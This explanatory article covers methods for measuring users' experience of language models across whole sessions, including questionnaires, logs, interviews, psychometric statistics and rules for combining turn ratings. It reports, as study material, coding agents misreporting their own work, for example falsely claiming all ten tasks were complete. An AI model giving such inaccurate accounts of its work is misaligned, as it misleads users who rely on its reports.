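# Measuring how users experience a language model over a long session

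## What a session-level instrument records

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers text with text. People who use one for work usually ask several questions, adding explanations and corrections as they go, sometimes for hours. Researchers use session-level measurement to find out how such a session went for the person, through questionnaires, interviews, records of the exchange and follow-up questions. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) traces the practice to a 1997 framework for spoken dialogue systems that drew on user feedback. Most research on how language models behave scores one reply at a time instead.

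A hypothetical session shows why the choice of method matters. A developer spends two and a half hours working with a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to let customers register extra internet addresses on their accounts. The agent explains the old code clearly, proposes a sensible design, builds the form and writes tests. Near the end, she asks it to go through the whole task list, and it reports that all ten items are complete. When she tries to add an address, the program fails because the database has no column for it, and she ends the afternoon with nothing she can release.

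Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. In one session, a developer asked for an item-by-item check, the agent replied that all ten tasks were in place, and the developer then ran into an error about a missing column. Agents misreported their own work in this way in about 23% of the 16,118 breakdowns that the researchers identified.

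The developer's afternoon is one *session*, a continuous stretch of work or talk between a user and a model, from the user's first message until the user stops. Suppose it had thirty *turns*, a turn being one user message and the model's reply. A *log* is a time-stamped record of what happened, made by software or by the user. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions, with the prompts, the commands, the file edits and the time each step took. A *probe* is a short question that a researcher asks the user during or after the session, such as "Do you expect this to work?" just before she tries the form. A *session-level instrument* is a fixed set of questions, log fields or both that describes a whole session.

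### Grading replies and asking users

The usual study of a model's behaviour runs as follows. Researchers write a fixed set of prompts, perhaps five hundred. They send each one to the model in a fresh conversation and store the reply. A grader, who may be a person with a marking scheme or a second language model, gives each reply a score, and the researchers report the average:

$$\text{model score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{score}(\text{reply}_i)$$

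*Single-output scoring* grades each reply on its own, without asking users about the session as a whole. It takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it on a new model the day it comes out. A grader who failed three of the developer's thirty replies would give the model a score of 90%.

In a session-level study, each participant starts with her own purpose. Her first prompt depends on what she already knows, and each later prompt depends on the previous reply, so no two sessions contain the same prompts. When she stops, she judges the session against her original purpose. The unit of analysis is therefore the session. Thirty turns with one person are not thirty independent observations, because an early misunderstanding affects every later turn. A hundred sessions of thirty turns contain three thousand turns but yield only a hundred judgements.

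A session-level instrument also changes who does the judging. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sorts measures by whether they cover the process or only the final output, whether they come from the user or an outsider, and whether they concern quality or preference, such as enjoyment. Together these distinctions give eight kinds of measure. Conventional benchmarks, the standard test sets for models, provide only one of the eight, an outsider's view of the quality of an output.

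An outside rater who reads the whole conversation still can't observe how the user experienced it. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the overall success of each logged session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Yet in the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in their data, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of all prompts. The two figures are compatible, since correcting an agent may be an ordinary way to get good work out of it. Users may also find it exhausting, but the researchers didn't ask them.

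A user's silence is also hard to interpret. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 63% as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of trouble. That share fell to 50% in conversations of more than one turn, so users do show more signs of trouble in longer exchanges. In one common pattern, which they call the silent mismatch, ChatGPT gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user had in mind. But the labeling model inferred these failures from the outside, after the users had left, and some of the silent users may have been content. Asking a single question at the end of the conversation would have helped to distinguish them from users who were dissatisfied but didn't say so.

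Timing matters more for a user's verdict than for a grader's. The developer would probably have given top marks if a researcher had asked her just after the "ten out of ten" reply, but not two minutes later. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, ask users of their coding platform for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent finishes a piece of work, while the memory is fresh, and average the ratings within a session. But averaging can hide a failed session. If a user gives twenty-nine segments five stars and the last segment one star, the average is 4.87, even if the session produced nothing usable.

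*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* points out that a verdict on the whole session cannot identify the turn that caused it. Such a verdict can also give too little weight to the few turns that decided whether the user was satisfied. Developers need to know where the trouble started to repair a model, so it makes sense to keep a log beside the questionnaire and let users mark the turn where things went wrong. These limits are a weaker reason to give up the overall verdict, because the meaning of a turn often depends on other parts of the session. Tang and colleagues had their software read each session as a whole because a complaint may make sense only in light of an instruction the user gave several messages earlier.

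Simulations show how far context can lower a model's performance. The experiments in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into fragments and fed them to models over several turns. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were passive and never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. Real users do correct them, so the drop they would experience may be smaller than 25 points.

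Real users can do badly even when a model does well on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without users on the same ten medical scenarios. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 people to work through the scenarios, most of them with help from one of those models. The people with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group that used web searches or its own knowledge did better.

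The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the size of the gap may have changed. More importantly here, participants were acting out someone else's illness and their answers were graded against doctors' answer keys, so the study measured the outcome of a conversation but not whether people felt it had helped them.

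### Four things to ask about

A single satisfaction score does not distinguish between the different ways a session can go wrong. The developer spent two and a half hours without reaching her goal, and she believed a false report. If the agent had declined to touch the database, she would have had another complaint. Instruments can cover four domains. *Goals* concerns whether the user got what she came for. *User calibration* is how closely her confidence in the model, or in her own predictions about it, matches what the model does. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request, for safety reasons or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Strain* is the mental effort, time pressure and frustration that the session causes.

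| Domain | Sample question | Sample log field |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | How much of what you came for did you get? (1 = none, 5 = all) | What the user did with the result: used it, changed it or threw it away |
| User calibration | How likely is it that this works as the model described? (0–100%) | Whether it worked when the user tried it |
| Refusals | How reasonable was the model's refusal? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely; or "there was none") | What the user did next: rephrased, dropped the request or left |
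| Strain | How much effort did this session take? (1 = very little, 5 = a great deal) | Number of times the user had to correct the model |

A log field can show that a user kept the model's code, but not whether she read it. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a test of coding agents with simulated users, argues that votes, spontaneous feedback and retained code each capture only part of the user's experience.

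Measuring calibration requires both the question, which asks how confident the user is in a prediction, and the field, which records whether the prediction came true. If a user makes ten predictions with an average confidence of 90% and six come true, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. One session rarely includes enough predictions to estimate one person's calibration reliably, so researchers have to pool data across sessions or users.

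Logs are weakest at measuring strain. Baumann and colleagues use the number of characters a user types per hundred lines of finished code as a stand-in for mental effort, but they note that this leaves out time spent reading and planning. In *AI-Wrapped*, Fang, Karny and colleagues (2026) analysed a year of chat histories from 82 volunteers. They suggest recording users' mental and emotional load alongside measures of productivity.

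### Turning answers into measurements

An *item* is a question or statement that receives its own score. Many items use a *Likert scale*, a row of ordered answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales for Health, Social, and Behavioral Research* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) reports that scales with five to seven points give more consistent answers than scales with two or three, and that the gain levels off after seven. It recommends five points when the answers run from none of a quality to a lot of it, and seven when they run between opposites, such as dissatisfied and satisfied.

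Researchers usually ask several questions about one domain and combine the answers, so that the quirks of any one wording matter less, but this makes the questionnaire longer. Boateng and colleagues warn that respondents may settle for an answer that is merely good enough, and someone who has just spent a frustrating afternoon with a coding agent seems likely to do so.

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement when it is repeated under the same conditions. *Validity* is whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* (Tavakol and Dennick, 2011) explains that an instrument cannot be valid unless it is reliable. Reliability does not guarantee validity, however. For example, three items meant to measure trust in the model might instead measure how pleasantly it writes. Users could answer them with perfect consistency, and the score would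 still not measure trust.

The most common statistic for reliability is *Cronbach's alpha*, which expresses how far the items of a scale vary together. In its standardised form,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where *k* is the number of items and *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs of items. (A correlation of 1 means that two items rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Another way to picture it, which *We Can Do Better*, a guide for beginners, offers, is to split the items into two halves in every possible way, compare the halves each time, and average the results. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 2.0/2.5, or 0.80. Many researchers accept 0.70 or more.

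A higher alpha is not always better, because it can come from items that repeat one another. Four items that ask whether the user "got what she wanted", "achieved her aim", "reached her goal" and "obtained the desired result" might correlate at 0.9. Alpha would then be 0.97, but answering three of the four would be a waste of the user's time. Tavakol and Dennick treat values above 0.90 as a hint of such repetition, while Boateng and colleagues accept values up to 0.95. Whichever cut-off is used, researchers still need to read the items to check whether they repeat one another.

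Alpha also rises with the number of items. A review of dementia questionnaires, *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, cites a scale that mixes three unrelated subjects. Its alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with eighteen. The formula reproduces both figures if items on the same subject correlate at 0.30 and all other pairs at zero. The average correlation rises only from 0.06 to 0.09, so most of the increase in alpha comes from the added items. A long questionnaire on goals, calibration, refusals and strain could therefore have a respectable alpha without measuring any single thing, which is why Tavakol and Dennick advise a separate alpha for each concept.

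*Factor analysis* helps researchers decide which items belong together. It looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among all the items. Each item receives a *loading* on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. Boateng and colleagues recommend keeping items that load at 0.40 or above and collecting ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in all. For a session-level instrument, each of those respondents must complete a long session.

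If the items on effort load on one factor and the items on goals load on another, users distinguish effort from goals. If all the items load on a single factor, the domains may truly be correlated, or users' general impression of the model may have influenced all their answers (a *halo effect*). Factor analysis alone cannot separate these explanations.

Evidence that the questionnaire is valid has to come from outside it. A goals score should predict whether the user is still using the result the following week, and a strain score should not just duplicate the goals score.

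*Test-retest reliability* is the agreement between two sets of answers that the same people give at different times. The review *Psychometric properties of leadership scales for health professionals* required a gap of 2 to 14 days and a correlation above 0.70. This procedure is hard to apply to sessions because nobody can have the same session twice. A user who answers again after ten days is working from memory and may have learned something in the meantime. If the developer found a second fault on Thursday, her lower score on Friday corrects her earlier one, but the procedure would count the difference as measurement error.

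When researchers compare two models or two groups of users, they often report the difference as *Cohen's d*, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_2-1)s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here *M* is a group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* its size. If users of one model rate their strain at 4.6 out of 7, users of another rate theirs at 4.0, and the pooled standard deviation is 1.2, then *d* is 0.5. As a rough guide, the statistician Jacob Cohen called a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings varied less within each group, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.6, the same 0.6-point gap would give a *d* of 1.0, so a study that reports *d* should also report the raw averages.

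## Questionnaires and interviews given after a session

Most researchers who study how people experience a language model ask them about it afterwards. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (Seaborn, 2025) reviewed 58 reports on the use of ChatGPT, covering 64 studies and nearly 16,000 participants. Of the 143 outcome measures used in these studies, 92% were self-reports. The rest were mostly performance figures and observations of behaviour.

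Many of the reports leave it unclear what participants were rating. In 36% of the reports, the researchers did not name the model version, and in 95% they did not say whether participants had the free or the paid service. A satisfaction score for "ChatGPT" from 2023 may describe either GPT-3.5 or the considerably stronger GPT-4. Seaborn searched in December 2024 and left out preprints, so later studies may be more careful.

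### Four general scales

John Brooke wrote the *System Usability Scale* (SUS) at the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1986. It has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use" and "I found the system unnecessarily complex". Users answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones critical, so researchers reverse the even ones before adding up:

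$$\text{SUS} = 2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i - 1) + \sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5 - x_i)\right]$$

The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. To make it easier to interpret, researchers matched average scores to adjectives: about 51 corresponds to "OK", 71 to "good" and 86 to "excellent".

Critical statements were meant to catch people who agree with everything, but some respondents overlook the change of direction, and some researchers forget to reverse the answers. *Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement* (Swacha, Radliński and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a version with ten favourable statements. The 231 students, at four European universities, gave ChatGPT an average of 75.67, which counts as "good" but is close to the 75 a student would have scored by ticking "agree" ten times.

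In earlier studies, ChatGPT's scores ranged from 64.5, among 194 people in Saudi Arabia asking clinical questions, to 87.5, among ten people in China using it for environmental education. Small samples account for some of this spread. When Swacha and colleagues drew random groups of ten from their own data, the group's average score differed from the full sample's by about 4 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for groups of 100. They also found that scores depended on how often people used ChatGPT and how well they knew it. Their students were rating ChatGPT based on their general experience of it. The same ten statements describe a particular session only if researchers give them to users right after it ends and ask about that session.

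Even then, the SUS doesn't cover goals, user calibration or refusals. One statement reads "I felt very confident using the system", but the scale doesn't measure whether that confidence was justified. Its statements about complexity and awkwardness touch on strain, but none covers mental effort or time pressure. The developer who lost her afternoon to a missing database column could honestly agree that the agent was easy to use and quick to learn.

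The *User Experience Questionnaire* (UEQ) uses 26 pairs of opposites instead of statements, such as "annoying" and "enjoyable" or "complicated" and "easy". Users mark one of seven points between the two words. Researchers score the points from −3 to +3 and average the pairs into six scales: attractiveness, perspicuity (how easy the product is to understand), efficiency, dependability, stimulation and novelty. Dependability includes the pair "unpredictable" and "predictable", which is close to user calibration. But it records whether the model seemed predictable, and the developer would have called her agent predictable until the last few minutes. The UEQ has no items on refusals or the user's goals, and it covers strain only through words like "complicated" and "inefficient".

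Other researchers wrote scales specifically for chatbots. The *Chatbot Usability Questionnaire* (CUQ) has eight favourable and eight critical statements on topics such as the chatbot's personality, how it explains its purpose and how it handles errors. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with scoring reversed for the critical statements. Researchers convert the total, which can be at most 64, to a score out of 100.

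In *A nurse versus a chatbot*, Tawfik, Ghallab and Moustafa (2023) gave the CUQ to 50 women in Egypt who had used a chatbot for advice on the side effects of chemotherapy. The women's average score was 78.03 out of 100. Six of them strongly disagreed that the chatbot's personality was "realistic and engaging", yet none agreed with any of the eight critical statements, including that it "seemed too robotic". People may find it easier to withhold praise than to endorse a criticism, in which case whether a statement is worded as praise or criticism affects the score.

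That chatbot picked its replies from a prepared collection, and the CUQ suits such systems. The CUQ item closest to describing a refusal is that the chatbot "failed to recognise a lot of my inputs", but a language model that declines a request has usually recognised it. The CUQ also leaves out calibration. It covers goals only by asking whether the responses were useful, and strain only by asking about confusion and complexity.

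The *11-item Chatbot Usability Scale* (BUS-11) grew out of *The Chatbot Usability Scale* (2021), in which Borsci, Malizia and colleagues objected that the SUS and similar questionnaires do not cover conversation. They gathered 27 qualities that a chatbot might have from earlier literature, and 29 designers and users judged how much each one mattered. The respondents kept 17, including trustworthiness, and dropped personality and enjoyment. However, they were judging customer-service chatbots, and people who talk to a language model for hours might choose differently. Focus groups and a pilot led to a 15-item scale, which later work cut to 11 items, none of which mentions trust.

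Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Usability Scale in Chinese Users*, translated the BUS-11 and tested it with 214 people and ten chatbots. Each participant did one task with each of three randomly assigned chatbots and filled in the scale after each task. One task was to ask the online shop Taobao's service bot about membership benefits, and another was to have Kimi, a general language model, explain a hepatitis B test. This should have produced 642 evaluations, but the researchers ended up with 438. They excluded questionnaires completed in less than five minutes, although the average time in their pilot was only 5 minutes 20 seconds, so they probably lost some quick but careful respondents.

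Cronbach's alpha for the whole scale was 0.92. A factor analysis of nine of the items found three factors: ease of access (two items), quality of the interaction (three) and quality of the information (four). Together they explained 56.1% of the variance in the answers. The analysis excluded the privacy and waiting-time items because each is the only item on its topic.

These figures do not fit the alphas that Ma and colleagues report for the three groups of items, which are 0.79, 0.91 and 0.93. Turning the formula for alpha around gives the average correlation within each group:

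$$\bar r = \frac{\alpha}{k-(k-1)\alpha}$$

The average correlations are about 0.65, 0.77 and 0.77. A group of *k* items with average correlation *r̄* contributes 1 + (*k* − 1)*r̄* units of shared variance, so the groups contribute 1.65, 2.54 and 3.31, for a total of 7.50 out of a possible 9. Three factors should then explain at least 83% of the variance. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two come from different data, and until someone resolves this, the division into three subscales is unconfirmed. The researchers also gave participants no other usability questionnaire, so their study offers no evidence that the Chinese version agrees with the SUS.

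BUS-11 does have an item on goals, but it combines two claims: the chatbot "understands what I want and helps me achieve my goal". The developer's agent understood what she wanted but did not get her to her goal, so no answer she could give would be correct.

| Scale | Goals | User calibration | Refusals | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUS | Left out | Left out | Left out | Complexity and awkwardness only |
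| UEQ | Left out | Whether the product seemed predictable | Left out | "Complicated" and "inefficient" only |
| CUQ | Whether responses were useful | Left out | Left out | Confusion and complexity only |
| BUS-11 | One item, combined with understanding | Whether responses seemed accurate | Left out | Waiting time only |

None of the four scales covers refusals or compares what a user believed with what turned out to be true. To measure strain properly, researchers can add a workload questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index.

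### Telling two models apart

Companies replace their models often, so a useful questionnaire should show whether users are better off with the new one. *Detecting Experiential Differences Between LLM Versions Using Psychometric Scales* (van der Maden, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a journaling app. The study assigned 17 people to a version running on Claude 2.0 and 22 to one running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable successor. Participants had a written conversation with the model about a personal experience, lasting about nine minutes on average, and then answered established psychological scales on reflection, emotional awareness, motivation, autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection).

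The newer model scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on all six (on a scale of 1 to 5), but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers still conclude that such scales can detect "subtle but consistent differences" between versions.

Their statistics contain an inconsistency. For both relatedness and emotional awareness, they report averages of 4.05 and 3.90, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10. (A standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one.) The *t* statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its uncertainty, should then be about the same for both scales:

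$$t \approx \frac{4.05-3.90}{\sqrt{0.08^2+0.10^2}} \approx 1.2$$

The paper reports *t* values of 1.68 for relatedness and 0.64 for emotional awareness. Rounding can't explain either figure, because it would only allow a correct value between about 1.0 and 1.3. The effect sizes are also wrong. With groups of 22 and 17, a *t* of 1.68 corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 0.54, but the paper reports 0.34, and the published averages imply about 0.38. These errors don't change the main result, because a significant difference would have required a *t* of about 2.03.

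The agreement among the six scales is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 39 people answered all of them. If the 22 who got the newer model happened to be more contented, or to give higher marks in general, their scores would have been higher on every scale.

The study was too small to settle the matter either way. Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, which means that they would detect a real difference of a given size in 80% of repetitions. For two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

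$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.34^2} \approx 136$$

Detecting the reported *d* of 0.34 would take about 272 people in total, seven times as many as van der Maden and colleagues recruited. With groups the size of theirs, the chance of detecting it was below 20%. For emotional awareness, with a reported *d* of 0.13, each group would need about 930 people.

Samples this large are hard to manage when sessions are long. If each of the 272 people worked for two and a half hours, as the developer did, the study would take 680 hours of participants' time. Having every participant use both models, in random order, would reduce the number needed because it removes differences between generous and strict raters. If a person's two ratings correlated at 0.5, 68 people would be enough, though each would have to complete two sessions and would start the second with whatever they had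 learned in the first.

### Testing for a halo effect

A halo effect could also make several scales rise and fall together. The HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), offers a way to test for this effect because it asked people similar questions in two formats.

The project began with a pilot of 514 people, chosen to be representative of the US population. Each did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or a trip around Europe, with a different model for each, and afterwards rated 30 aspects of the experience. The researchers had expected five factors, but the estimated correlation between two of them, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate this high means that participants' answers gave no basis for telling the two apart.

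The researchers settled on four factors instead:

| Factor | Items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 |

They call these alphas excellent. But by the formula for alpha, eight items with an alpha of 0.969 have an average correlation of about 0.80, and two of the four values exceed even the 0.95 limit that Boateng and colleagues allow. Some of the ratings were near-synonyms, such as effectiveness and usefulness, and some of the qualities may actually be correlated, since a model that reasons well should complete more tasks. A halo effect would raise the correlations between ratings further.

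In the main study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models, two at a time. Each participant chose a topic and wrote messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, and typically six, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie on each of the four factors, and then on the conversation overall.

A halo effect does not explain all the overlap, because it would have led people who preferred one model overall to prefer it on everything. Participants declared a tie in 10% of the overall verdicts and in 65% of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, so most of those who had a favourite did not call it the more trustworthy of the two.

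The ties alone do not rule out a halo effect, because people might name a winner on trust only when their general preference is strong. If so, the models should rank in roughly the same order on every question. But Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning and eighth on communication and on fluidity, while Mistral's Magistral Medium came second on fluidity and twelfth on trust. Some of this variation is probably noise, since many of the models were too close to separate. Still, the ties and the rankings together make it unlikely that general preference explains all of the answers.

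A halo effect may account for part of this. Researchers could check how often the people who did name a winner on trust had also chosen that model overall. A more decisive test would be to make a model's replies warmer without changing their content. If users then rate its reasoning more highly, the increase is a halo effect.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that ties also occur because ordinary conversations seldom test a model's trustworthiness. Someone who has just discussed recipes has little basis for rating it. Questions about refusals pose the same problem when the session had none, and a form without a "does not apply" option would record a made-up opinion.

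### What users say in interviews

Fixed questions cover only what their writers thought to ask. Interviews can bring up other topics but are expensive, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the cost with CLUE, a system in which a language model conducts the interviews. They recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chatted for 10 to 15 minutes, on any subject, with one of six models, without knowing which. GPT-4o then received the transcript and interviewed the worker about it. It asked whether the chatbot had understood the worker, met their needs and given credible information, and what could be better. It also asked for a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 1,206 of 1,989 sessions after removing incomplete and careless ones.

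Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted the answers by subject and scored each one as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good). Converting every average to its position between the bottom and the top of its scale makes them comparable:

| Measure | Average | Position on its scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rating that users gave when asked | 4.58 out of 5 | 90% |
| Coded answers: understanding | 2.60 out of 3 | 80% |
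| Coded answers: credibility | 2.36 out of 3 | 68% |
| Coded answers: met needs | 2.29 out of 3 | 65% |
| Coded answers: general impression | 1.97 out of 3 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that users find all the models mediocre but rate them leniently. The ratings do show signs of a *ceiling effect*, where ratings cluster so near the top of a scale that it cannot separate good from better. Many users gave a perfect 5, and the averages for the six models ranged only from 4.38 to 4.71. The workers had been paid for a short chat about something they liked, with nothing at stake, so they had little reason to be unhappy.

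Llama 3 had the highest average rating but the second-lowest score for general impression, while DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest average rating but the second-highest score. A ceiling effect narrows the gaps between models' ratings but should leave the models in roughly the same order, so the ratings and the coded answers must differ in something besides leniency.

Errors in the coding are a likely cause. The word "mediocre" rests mainly on the general-impression score, the category that the coding model handled worst. In a sample checked by hand, only 71% of the answers filed there belonged there. If the misfiled ones were replies to the question about improvements, they would be largely complaints. If all the misfiled 29% received the lowest score, the remaining answers would average (1.97 − 0.29)/0.71, or 2.37, which is 68% of the way up the scale and in line with credibility and met needs.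 Misfiling could thus explain why general impressions looked so much worse than everything else, but the corrected score would still be about 20 percentage points below the users' own ratings.

The rest of the gap might come from how the model scored the answers. The researchers prompted it for a number from 1 to 3 without explaining what each number meant, so a short, contented reply such as "it was helpful" could easily have received a 2. In the one annotated interview that the researchers print, the human annotators gave a 3 to a plain "Yes I do". The researchers compared the model's scores with human ones and found a rank correlation of 0.77 for general impressions, but rank correlation only measures whether two raters put the answers in the same order. If the model had scored every answer lower than the humans did by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. Comparing the average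 human and model scores on the same answers would show whether the model scored them lower.

On this evidence, the 4.58 is probably too generous to be much use for comparing models, but we can't conclude that users find them mediocre. The coded answers on understanding, credibility and needs suggest that users' opinion is somewhere in between.

The interviewer may also have influenced the answers. In the printed example, GPT-4o responds to praise with "I'm glad to hear that" and then asks for more detail about what was good. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures such behaviour, for example by counting leading questions and remarks meant to build rapport. The study tested five AI interviewers on 450 people and on simulated participants. The results with simulated participants predicted those with real people, with an average correlation of 0.86. Researchers could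 use simulated participants to screen an interviewer for leading questions before using it in a study.

Despite these problems, the CLUE interviews produced information that none of the four general scales would have. One participant said that the chatbot probably wouldn't have been able to respond about the election or the Los Angeles fires, and never asked about them because they expected a refusal. Neither a log nor a questionnaire limited to refusals that had occurred would have recorded that expectation.

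### Scales of dependence and attachment

Some newer questionnaires measure a person's relationship with language models over months. The *LLM-D12* has twelve statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) for the model they use most. Six concern instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model for tasks and decisions, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The other six concern relationship dependency, such as "I share details about my private life with it". Tran, El-Haj and colleagues gave a Spanish version to 386 people in Spain who used a model almost daily or felt that they depended on one (*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, 2026). The two sets of statements formed separate factors, as they had in English and Arabic, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.85.

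The *Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory* (HAABI) measures emotional ties to an AI. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people who had formed such ties, turned their answers into statements and tested these on 673 users in China. The final 20 items cover the feeling that the bond is real, anxiety about losing the AI, confiding in it and romantic intimacy. The researchers had to drop every reverse-scored item because these items formed a separate factor, a problem similar to one critics had found with the SUS. People who regarded their AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 on a scale of 1 to 5, while those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17.

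Neither scale can replace a measure of a single session. The developer's lost afternoon should lower her goals score at once, but it would hardly change how much she relies on coding agents in general. But test-retest reliability is easier to check for these scales than for a rating of one session, because dependence and attachment presumably change slowly.

Scores on the long-term scales may still help explain session ratings. Tran and colleagues found that people who scored higher on either kind of dependency considered their main model more trustworthy. If one group in a study happens to include more of these people, it may report greater trust even if both groups used the same model. Researchers could check for this by giving participants the LLM-D12 once, before their first session.

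## Ratings of single replies compared with ratings of whole conversations

Users have to complete a whole session before they can rate it. Ratings of single replies are easier to collect, because *third-party raters*, people who judge a conversation they did not take part in, can supply them in bulk. If researchers could work out a session's rating from the ratings of its replies, they would have little need to ask users about the session.

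Suppose a woman is planning a conference for 80 people, some of them wheelchair users, and tells the model at the start that the venue must be step-free. The model gives her twenty replies. In the twelfth it switches to a cheaper venue whose entrance is up a flight of stairs, and the remaining replies plan the catering and the timetable for that building. She finds out about the stairs after the session and then rates each reply on its own merits. Eighteen get a 5, a rambling one gets a 2 and the twelfth gets a 1. The average is

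$$\frac{18 \times 5 + 2 + 1}{20} = 4.65$$

That looks like an almost perfect session, but she has a plan she can't use. Other rules for combining the same ratings give very different results:

| Rule | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | All replies equally | 4.65 |
| Minimum | The worst reply | 1 |
| Last reply | The final reply | 5 |
| Peak-and-end | The average of the most intense moment (here the worst) and the last | 3 |

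The peak-and-end rule comes from 1990s research on pain. Patients' memories of a medical procedure depended mostly on its worst moment and its final minutes, and hardly at all on how long it lasted.

Suppose instead that the organiser notices the stairs at once and the model finds a step-free venue in its thirteenth reply. She might give the same twenty ratings in the same order, but she now has a plan that works. Any score computed only from the twenty ratings would be the same for both sessions, because the ratings don't show whether later replies repaired the mistake or built on it.

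*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) is designed to supply some of this information automatically. It stores the facts and commitments from each turn as a network and checks every new reply against it for contradictions. It then combines the scores of the turns, giving recent ones more weight and adjusting for whether quality is rising or falling. But it only partly detects replies that drop an earlier constraint without saying so, which was the organiser's problem.

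### Evidence for the four rules

A rule that fails in the organiser's case might still work for most conversations. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found that the mean worked well for conversational search, in which people look for information by asking questions in a chat. In the study, 51 users at a university brought their own questions, and 25 other people played the part of the search system. After each conversation, the users rated every turn from 0 to 4 and then the session as a whole. The researchers took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tested whether they could identify the satisfactory one from the turn ratings. Choosing the conversation with the higher mean rating was correct in 86.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

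However, these conversations had only about three replies each, and one bad reply lowers the mean less in a longer conversation. The mean is 3.67 when one reply is rated 1 and two are rated 5, but 4.8 when one is rated 1 and nineteen are rated 5. The users also rated the whole conversation right after rating its replies, which, as Chu and colleagues point out, encouraged them to base one rating on the other.

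The minimum rule is too strict for some conversations. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had third-party raters score 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five people judged each conversation, rating three of the recommender's replies and then the whole conversation. Of the replies the raters found irrelevant, 43% came from conversations they found satisfactory overall. The figure for relevant replies was 96%, so a bad reply still counted against a conversation. But a poor film suggestion is easy to correct, and these results are weak evidence about failures that make all the later replies useless.

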